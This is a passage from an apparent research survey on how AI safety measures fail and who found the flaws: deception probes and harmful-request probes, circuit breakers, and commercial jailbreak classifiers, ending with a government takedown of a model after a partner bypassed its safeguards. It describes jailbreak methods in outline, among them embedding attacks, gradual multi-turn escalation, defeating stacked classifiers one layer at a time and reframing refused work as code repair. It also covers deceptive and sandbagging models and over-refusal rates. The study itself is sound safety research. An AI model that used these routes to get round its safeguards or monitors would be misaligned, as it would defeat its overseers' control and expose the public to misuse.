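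This argument shows that the published scores for deception probes, good or bad, are hard to interpret, not that the probes fail. Cooney and colleagues found direct evidence of the problem in one part of Liars' Bench, where an automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies. That part takes its questions from WMDP, the unlearning benchmark, and the same team estimated that roughly a third of WMDP's questions may have wrong or ambiguous answers.

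Cooney and colleagues tried to create clearer examples by training models to keep a secret and checking that the secret appeared in the models' written reasoning. One model treated every user as female. It used feminine forms when translating into French, but said no when asked whether it knew the user's gender. Across 13 such models, Apollo's method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, down from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gets 0.5.) The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, even though its threshold did barely better than guessing.

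The team's new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate AI that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues concluded that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes. They still think a detector could be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it only detects something that tends to accompany lying.

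A model can mislead people without saying anything false, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models do this reliably. A probe that detects only falsehood could miss such answers even if lies were labeled perfectly and the probe worked as intended.

### Probes for harmful requests

Other probes flag user requests that look malicious. These probes learned the wrong thing, even though labels should be less of a problem because it is easier to tell whether a request is harmful than whether a model is lying.

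In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on standard collections of harmful and harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests. One of the training sets was the list of forbidden questions that Shen and colleagues had used to measure jailbreaks in 2023.

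The researchers, from universities in Singapore, China and the United States, then looked for what the probes had learned. A much older kind of classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did almost as well on the original collections. The team also replaced the harmful part of each request, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. Most of the false alarms disappeared after the team reworded the requests, which suggests that the probes had been relying on phrasing. The probes also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

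Part of this failure comes from the training data, which didn't require the probes to distinguish bombs from bread, so more varied examples might help. The size of the drop also depends on the measure. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites an earlier result of Fomin's in which similar classifiers lost 8–16 points of AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, a much smaller drop. David and Fomin, who work at the security firm Zenity, improved detection of unfamiliar attacks by up to about four points by instructing the model to classify the request before the probe reads its activations. This worked about as well when the categories were just "A" and "B". They don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

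### Company teams and negative results

| Find | First public | Finder | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probes fail on negated sentences, and CCS can fail to find truth | June 2023 | Academics | Meta's LLaMA |
| CCS finds the most prominent feature | December 2023 | Company researchers | Google models, open and private |
| Probes for harmful requests rely on wording | September 2025 | Academics | Open-weight |
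| Labels for deception are unreliable | November 2025 | Company researchers, one of them an author of Apollo's probe | Mainly Google's |
| Apollo's threshold doesn't match its method | June 2026 | Government testers | Open-weight |

Company researchers found more of the flaws in probes than they did in watermarks or unlearning, and hobbyists found none of the probe flaws in the table. The company researchers were testing other groups' work, since CCS came from two universities and Apollo's probe from Apollo, but it was work their own employers might want to use.

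White-box access doesn't explain Farquhar and colleagues' part in finding the flaws. A probe needs a model's activations, which aren't available through a chat account but are available from open-weight models. Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on both Chinchilla, a private Google model, and T5, which Burns's team had used, and often got similar results. University researchers could have done the T5 experiments, and the theorem didn't require a model. Private access matters more for testing whether a probe works on the newest commercial models. Money was a modest obstacle. According to the acknowledgements in the journal version of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann used computing time from the Center for AI Safety, and Azaria and Mitchell gave them the code and data for the method they later criticised.

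A better explanation is that no product depended on CCS, so a hobbyist couldn't break it in a chat window, and a company that published its failure had no customers to reassure. But David and Fomin report that developers increasingly use probes to monitor AI agents, and that some probes already run at production scale. A company that discovers a flaw in a probe protecting its own product will have more reason to keep quiet about it.

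Researchers also got credit for negative results. Farquhar's and Levinstein's papers are almost entirely about failure, and Smith and colleagues published a long paper arguing that their field lacked the examples it needed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues reported the failure of their own method in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026). The team, from MATS and Anthropic, had trained whole models, rather than small probes, to recognise their own lies. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70–0.75 on others. Anthropic published the result on its research blog, and the team released its data for others to use.

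Testing on unfamiliar lies is now common. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes such a test in its study of how much access auditors need. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, 19 teams competed for a month in July 2026 to build the best lie detector. EleutherAI argues that such research needs models that outsiders can afford to run and whose internals they can inspect.

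It is hard to say how much the prospect of credit encouraged people to look for flaws, because only published failures are visible. Hopkins and colleagues could report a failure without contradicting any earlier claim of their own. Apollo's researchers had already published a strong result. They warned that their threshold was fragile, but another team found the mismatch in the code.

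## Circuit breakers: from publication to failure

Unlike probes, which read a model's internal states, circuit breakers change them. Zou and colleagues at the firm Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety described the technique in June 2024. Gray Swan released the code and two protected models the following month. By the end of August, an independent research group, a hobbyist, two academics and a team of professional testers had reported ways to bypass the technique.

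### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues expected circuit breakers to work against any attack because they assumed the internal states behind harmful text were "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Much of the later evidence concerns this assumption.

Their main method, representation rerouting, works as follows:

1. The developers collect harmful requests and answers, which they get from a model without safety training. They also collect harmless conversations, including innocent questions that sound alarming.
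2. If the model already refuses harmful requests, they delete some of the requests from the harmful set and keep the answers. Otherwise the model might just refuse, and never enter the states that the training is meant to disable.
3. They run the model on both sets, alongside a frozen copy of the original, and compare the internal states of the two at chosen layers.
4. They adjust the model to make two losses small, one for harmful text x_h and one for harmless text x_r.

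L_harm = max(0, cos(h(x_h), h₀(x_h)))

L_keep = ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖

Here h is the internal state of the model in training and h₀ is that of the frozen copy. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore turns the state for harmful text away from its original direction until it reaches a right angle, and then stops. The second keeps the state for harmless text where it was. At step t of T, training minimises

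L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_keep

so all the weight is on breaking the harmful states at the start, and the two losses count equally by the end. The whole process took 20 minutes on one processor.

Circuit breaking grew out of RMU, an unlearning technique. Zou and colleagues also tried a version of RMU's loss for circuit breaking, but training did not converge.

### The original results

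Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on two open-weight models, about tenfold to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. Gray Swan also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other controls on internal states, and kept its weights private. Cygnet gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten test conditions, and its average attack success rate was 0.8%. On a model that reads images, circuit breakers cut the success rate of attacks using doctored pictures from 91% to 14.3%.

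Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with a probe that stops the model when it detects a harmful state. Across five test conditions, Llama 3 complied with 3.1% of harmful requests after rerouting and 6.8% with the better of two probes. With neither, it complied with 32.6%. The attacks were not designed to evade the probe, so its result probably overstates how well it works.

They called their method "highly robust against adversarial attacks" and hoped it would end the cycle of patching one attack after another. They acknowledged an important limit, that they had focused on single-turn conversations. They also reported that the method raised Llama 3's refusal rate on ordinary conversations in the WildChat collection from 2.2% to 6.2%, still far below the 20.6% of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

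### The first tests by outsiders

Within days of the code's release, a small independent group called Confirm Labs published three tests of the protected Llama 3. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reported that the model's refusal rate had risen from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Both sets of refusal figures seem to be right, because they come from different kinds of prompts. When a reader asked about the gap, Confirm Labs tried 200 WildChat prompts and found that the model refused 5.5% without circuit breakers and 9% with them, close to the original result. Most refusals in WildChat have nothing to do with danger. A model may decline to write about copyrighted characters, for instance. OR-Bench concentrates on prompts that an overcautious model wrongly refuses, and even there Claude 3 Opus refused only 9%. Llama 3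 with circuit breakers wouldn't help a user with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". Over-refusal matters for the security claim as well as for convenience, because the easiest way to make a model refuse more attacks is to make it refuse more of everything.

Thompson and Sklar also attacked the model. Many automated attacks search for text that will make a model begin its answer with a particular phrase of agreement, in the hope that it will then complete the answer. The protected model resisted these searches well, but it complied with one harmful request when Thompson and Sklar changed the target phrase. They called this a moderate weakness. They found a more serious one with a white-box tool they had already built, which chooses prompts by their effect on the model's internal states. The tool broke the model easily, even when they required the prompts to read as fluent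 text.

A commenter objected that Confirm Labs had tried several openings on a single request and then reported success on that same request. The commenter wanted to know how much more work the defence made for an attacker. If each success now took four times as many runs, that would be a very good result for circuit breakers. Another reader replied that a defence has to hold in the worst case, so even one break is informative. The two were in effect judging different claims, since one break counts against "highly robust" but can't show how much harder attacks have become. The original paper had already conceded that a few attacks succeed. Confirm Labs thought that circuit breakers generalised better than most defences and called the work a major step forward.

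Another commenter pointed out that Pliny the Liberator had broken Cygnet in three hours, and linked to Pliny's post on X from that July. A hobbyist's self-reported success would be weak evidence on its own, but professional testers were soon breaking Cygnet in large numbers.

### The embedding attack

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, questioned the low success rates that Zou and colleagues had reported for embedding attacks, 15.7% on the protected Mistral and 9.6% on the protected Llama 3. In these attacks, someone who has the model's weights sets a prompt's embeddings, the numbers that represent it inside the model, to values that no real word has. Work on other kinds of model had suggested that such an attack should always succeed if nothing limits the changes, so the low rates suggested that either the defence was remarkable or the attack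 was weak.

Schwinn and Geisler, both at the Technical University of Munich, changed how the search moved and where it started, which raised the attack's success rates on the two models to 57.2% and 51.7%. Without further tuning, they then checked 20 answers for each request over the course of the attack, and the rate reached 100% on both models. This test is easier for the attacker than the original because one harmful answer out of 20 counts as a success. But a real attacker would also keep the best answer, and all 20 came from a single run of the attack.

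Their 100% success rate is a narrower result than it sounds. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so other models shared the weakness. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat model unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can only enter text, and consider it relevant mainly to open-weight models. Zou and colleagues had also called it unrealistic, but they still offered their low attack success rates as a stand-in for the worst case. Those rates could no longer serve that purpose after 22 July.

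### Human attackers and longer conversations

The evidence on attackers who can only type turned out to be worse for circuit breakers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues had professional testers attack models this way. The testers worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, and most had worked on at least three leading models before release. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request and could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked.

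The human testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against the protected Llama 3. Six automated attacks on the same model succeeded on 8.3%, counting a request if any of the six worked. Against Cygnet, which Gray Swan had given permission to test, the testers succeeded on 70.4%, although the automated attacks in the original paper had scored zero. The testers' successful attacks took an average of 14 minutes on the protected Llama 3 and 16.5 on Cygnet. Cygnet had therefore done better than the protected Llama 3 on automated tests but worse against people, which is a good reason not to rank defences by automated tests alone.

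Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing human testers with automated attacks. The automated attacks had one turn each, and some needed the weights. The testers' skill also varied between defences. More seriously, nobody ran the human test on an undefended Llama 3, so the study doesn't show how much circuit breakers helped. Of the three defences with public weights that the testers attacked, rerouting failed least often; the others failed on 75.4% and 87.9% of requests. One tester said Cygnet refused to discuss simple, harmless things, which fits what Confirm Labs had found.

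Microsoft researchers made the missing comparison a year later. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated Crescendo, a jailbreak that approaches a harmful request in small steps, and tested it on ten harmful goals. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the protected Llama 3, only slightly less often than on the original model. Because the automatic scorer sometimes misjudged attempts, the team carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that they worked.

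The team then used those five conversations to see why. They trained a probe to tell the model's harmful states from its harmless ones, and it was 99.9% accurate on single-turn examples. Next they ran the model on the final, harmful answer from each conversation, varying how many of the earlier turns they included. The more turns they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the probe classed as harmful. The answer's words were identical each time, so the state behind a harmful output depends on the conversation that led to it. Five conversations are a small sample, but the finding contradicts the assumption on which Zou and colleagues had built the defence, and it explains why training on single exchanges didn't carry over to long ones.

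### Gray Swan's own contest

Gray Swan meanwhile offered the public cash prizes for breaking language models. According to *announcing the ultimate jailbreaking championship*, the contest opened on 7 September 2024 with 25 models, whose names the organisers hid from contestants. Breaking a model meant getting it to comply with three harmful requests. The first person to break each model earned $1,000, or $2,000 if it was one of the last five unbroken. The ten best contestants each got $1,000 and a chance of a job interview. Gray Swan (2024) reported 631 participants, 100,000 attempts and $40,000 in prizes.

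The testing was very cheap, at 40 cents an attempt. But Gray Swan's summary gives only totals, not results for individual models, so it adds nothing to the evidence on circuit breakers. The company turned the contest into a permanent platform that October, arguing that paid professional testers can't predict what the public will do to a model.

### Circuit breakers in 2026

Interest in the technique continued after the published breaks. In February 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft safety framework that listed circuit breakers among the safeguards it might use (xAI, 2025). In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including circuit breakers, against which they reached a 100% success rate.

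Researchers now mostly use circuit breakers as a baseline for newer defences, with mixed results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, found that they significantly reduce the success of most attacks but don't stop them altogether. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested them on 100 prompts from the automated search that Zou and others published in 2023. With circuit breakers, the share of safe responses rose from 44% to 74% on Mistral but fell from 84% to 65% on Llama 3. That fall is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where circuit breakers stopped nearly all attacks of this kind on Llama 3. This one result deserves little weight, because the newer paper promotes a rival method and researchers seldom work as hard on a competitor's defence as on their own.

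Some researchers build models that hide an ability unless the user gives a password, so that they can practise uncovering hidden abilities. Adding circuit breakers, a use that their authors didn't advertise, makes these models much harder to unlock. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a method that had recovered 99% of the hidden ability from an ordinary locked model recovered none from one with circuit breakers, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The password still restored the ability, so it hadn't been removed. Rerouting is still a real obstacle to fixed methods like these, which don't adapt to each prompt.

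*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats Schwinn and Geisler's short paper as part of the standard that any new defence acting on internal states now has to meet.

### Why the failures came so quickly

| Find | First public | Finder | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| More refusals of harmless prompts; weakness to new attack targets | July 2024 | Independent researchers | White-box |
| Jailbreak of Cygnet | July 2024 | Hobbyist | Black-box |
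| Embedding attack succeeds every time | July 2024 | Academics | White-box |
| Human attacks over several turns | August 2024 | Company researchers | Black-box |
| Why those attacks work | July 2025 | Company researchers | White-box |

Released weights only partly explain how quickly circuit breakers failed. Schwinn and Geisler thanked Zou and colleagues for the code and models, which had saved them considerable effort, and for help with the evaluation. Neither they nor Confirm Labs could have run their white-box attacks without the weights. But Microsoft's Harry Potter model was free to download from the start, and four months passed before anyone published a serious test of it. Cygnet's weights were never public, and it was broken about as quickly as the open models were.

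Eldan and Russinovich had asked people to look for remnants of a children's book. Zou and colleagues made a stronger claim, that they had a general answer to attacks nobody had thought of yet, so everyone with an attack had a reason to try it. The claim also contradicted what specialists expected, which is how Schwinn and Geisler knew where to look.

Above all, the finders had their tools ready. Confirm Labs was about to publish its white-box method. Schwinn had led the February study that used embedding attacks to recover Harry Potter facts, and Zou and colleagues had cited that study as the source of their own embedding test. Scale AI already employed experienced testers and had built a list of tactics over dozens of commercial projects. Each of them could test a new defence within weeks because they had already learned how to attack models well, which is the slow part. A funder who wants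 flaws found quickly would therefore do better to keep such people employed between targets than to assemble a team each time someone announces a defence.

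## Commercial classifiers: bounty hunters, government testers and a business partner

Anyone could download the models that circuit breakers protected, but the safeguards on leading commercial models run on the developers' own servers, where outsiders can study them only by sending requests or by invitation. Companies have therefore paid people to attack these safeguards and given government testers special access. A business partner found the most consequential flaw, which led to a US government order that took two models offline.

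### Layers of safeguards

Commercial developers no longer rely on refusal training alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection around a family of models that the company released in July:

1. Training teaches the model itself to refuse prohibited requests.
2. Probes read the internal states of the two larger models as they write. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the answer pauses while a separate check examines it.
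3. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, examines those conversations and blocks answers that break the rules.
4. Automated systems, and sometimes staff, review accounts that look suspicious over time. OpenAI can restrict or ban them.

Layers help most when they fail in different ways. If each of three layers missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get past all three. If they all missed the same attacks, three layers would be no better than one. OpenAI tries to avoid shared weaknesses by training the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system in step 3 caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity.

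Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, partly because a serious cyberattack may take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker with a 95% chance of getting any one request through would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 through in a row. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each step.

Anthropic made the safety margin, the range of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers also blocked requests that both attackers and defenders make, such as searching code for security flaws. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones that reach little beyond the margin, ones that unlock one harmful task, and universal ones.

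A wide margin inconveniences ordinary users. OpenAI says that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on previous models. It expects them to interfere with legitimate work too, so it lets people resend a blocked request to a less capable model.

### The Constitutional Classifiers bounties

Anthropic had tested a prototype of its classifiers in 2024. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to forbid. A language model used the list to write large numbers of example conversations. The team varied these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. The answer classifier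 scores the text as the model produces it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic invited experienced testers to attack the prototype, which guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found one.

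The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the team built a more practical version. They tested it on 10,000 model-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Unlike those prompts, people could adapt their attacks to the defence. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version with eight levels. To pass each level, participants had to get it to answer a forbidden question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one of them using a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

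The public contest took only slightly more time than the private one, but it produced the jailbreak that the private one had not. The public faced a more lenient version and different questions, so this doesn't prove that the public is better at finding flaws than invited experts. But it is a good reason not to assume that a safeguard will hold up because its previous version did. Anthropic still put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 that May.

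### Attacking one layer at a time

In June 2025, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues published *STACK*, a study of layered defences by the nonprofit FAR.AI with the UK AI Security Institute. They built their own defence from models they could control, with one classifier screening requests and another screening answers. An existing jailbreak method never got past the best version of this defence. An attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of the harmful requests, and on 33% when the team developed it against a substitute without prior access to the real target.

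They showed that an attacker may be able to defeat the layers separately. Suppose each of three layers lets through one random attempt in 100. An attacker who must get past all three at once needs about a million attempts. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep what worked against the others, needs about 300. Developers can make this harder by not revealing which layer blocked a request.

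FAR.AI and the institute could publish a detailed study because the defence was their own. When government testers attack a company's actual safeguards, they usually report the details only to the company.

### How long the UK institute takes

Davies, who also worked on *STACK*, leads a team at the institute that has spent two years searching for universal jailbreaks. He measures a model's safeguards by how long the team needs to break them. One model took about 10 minutes, and another released six months later took more than seven hours. The team has still broken every model it has tested.

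AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the change as a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort and notes that the comparison concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The figure measures whether a model complies, and the institute cautions that the answers might be inaccurate or useless to a novice.

Davies calls time a rough measure, and the 40-fold figure calls for caution. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing it. Anyone who learns how the later attack works could also repeat it in minutes rather than seven hours.

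The times also vary widely around the averages. Davies reports that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. One model took around five hours on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while people on social media post forbidden answers from the same model, because the company may have concentrated its defences on biology and the people posting may have asked about something else.

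Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and specialised training. More capable models did slightly better in a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, but the trend was far too weak to explain a 40-fold change. He saw much less progress on models whose weights the attacker can alter.

Attackers have also improved. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Two months later, OpenAI reported that AISI had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn tasks. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

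OpenAI prepared more heavily for GPT-5.6. Four private firms attacked its safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company tested the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

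The UK institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The drop from 10% to zero was a real improvement against one attack, but it was little evidence of how the system would handle attacks that OpenAI's search had missed.

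Part of the institute's speed comes from its access. OpenAI gave the institute's testers the exact wording of its policies, the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. *STACK* suggests that an attacker would want that feedback most. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI had also provided versions of its models without some guardrails, and had turned off selected safeguard layers so that testers could study the rest. A criminal with an ordinary account would probably need much longer, but would have no deadline.

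OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These results suggest the model's own refusals have improved a great deal. They can't be converted into hours of expert work, so they don't show how Astra would compare on the institute's measure.

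### What Amazon found in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws and combining them into complete attacks, so Fable 5's safeguards had to keep that ability from hundreds of millions of people. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards.

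Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in its first days on sale. The fullest public account of their method comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic privately showed Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

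Fable 5's weakness was that it treated two descriptions of overlapping work differently. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that an attacker could therefore use the same approach to find flaws in someone else's code. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris calls a test script, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

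### From a phone call to export controls

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

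Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. In that account, Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share a report on a national security threat, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns.

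On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A formal order followed at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan report that the US government had never explicitly stepped in to limit the release of a leading AI model.

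### The dispute over the finding

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, defended the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks considered any bypass serious if it let someone operate a cyberweapon. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

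Anthropic examined what the researchers had obtained and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic called the finding a borderline case within the safety margin, involving only routine defensive work.

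This is a strong argument about harm, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that other models could do similar work. Their support is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

The officials' worry makes more sense as a prediction. If a simple change of wording defeats a safeguard once, someone may find another change that reaches the more dangerous abilities behind it. But no public information about Amazon's finding shows that this had happened. Mythos stood out for finding flaws and combining them into attacks without human help, whereas Amazon's researchers did several of the steps by hand.

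Moussouris rejected the premise of the argument, writing "It's not a jailbreak" in a post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026). In her view, the researchers had made requests that defenders need to make every day, and the model had done what it should. She argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

She is persuasive about the value of such requests, but less so about the word "jailbreak". Fable 5 refused a task, then did much of it when the researchers described it differently. By the usual definition this was a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic later called it a way to bypass the safeguards. Her real disagreement is with where Anthropic set the boundary.

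The finding may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Tom's Hardware relays another report, from an unnamed source, that the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon over the military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

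### The new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had also begun work with Amazon and others on a shared scale for jailbreak severity, and opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks.

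The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the center, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had judged inadequate.

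The 99% figure applies to an attack that Anthropic had already studied, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after adapting to the new classifier. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier would more often block innocent requests during routine coding and debugging, which confirmed part of Moussouris's warning.

### Why a partner found what the testers had not

| Find | First public | Finder | Access |
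|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak of the Constitutional Classifiers demonstration | February 2025 | Member of the public | Black-box |
| Layers that fail one at a time | June 2025 | Independent researchers, with government testers | Black-box, on a defence they built |
| Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | April 2026 | Government testers | Arranged by OpenAI |
| Narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 | June 2026 | Business partner and rival | Black-box |
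| Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards | July 2026 | Government testers | Black-box, plus policies, monitor's reasoning and classifier labels |

The thousands of hours of earlier testing that Anthropic described found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within two days of the launch, Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, but its method was narrow and so does not contradict the earlier result. Earlier testers may have found similar methods and thought them too minor to matter. A company that concentrates on testing for universal jailbreaks can be unprepared for a narrow one that alarms the government.

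Amazon also had experience that most outsiders lacked. In April, it was one of the first 12 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model from Anthropic, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Its researchers tested Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, which let them compare the guarded model with a less guarded one. People who repair code for a living would also be likely to ask a model for repairs early on.

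Amazon's motives are harder to determine. It competed with Anthropic, but it also resold Anthropic's models, supplied much of its computing power and had invested at least $13 billion in the company. As an investor, Amazon would lose from a scandal, but it also had cloud customers to protect and, as a rival, might gain from Anthropic's trouble. Kahn reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

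Those connections probably affected the outcome more than the severity of the flaw did. When Pliny the Liberator made a broader claim about the same model, Anthropic denied it. Amazon's finding was narrower, but its chief executive could take it to the treasury secretary the same day.

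## Specialists who break many defences, and the AI agents that now do similar work

A few specialists break other people's defences year after year, across very different techniques, whereas Amazon's researchers found a flaw in one product, which their employer also sold. The specialists have worked longest on image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An attacker can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program no longer recognises the panda. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, and they have been looking for a good defence for more than a decade.

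### Three batches of image defences

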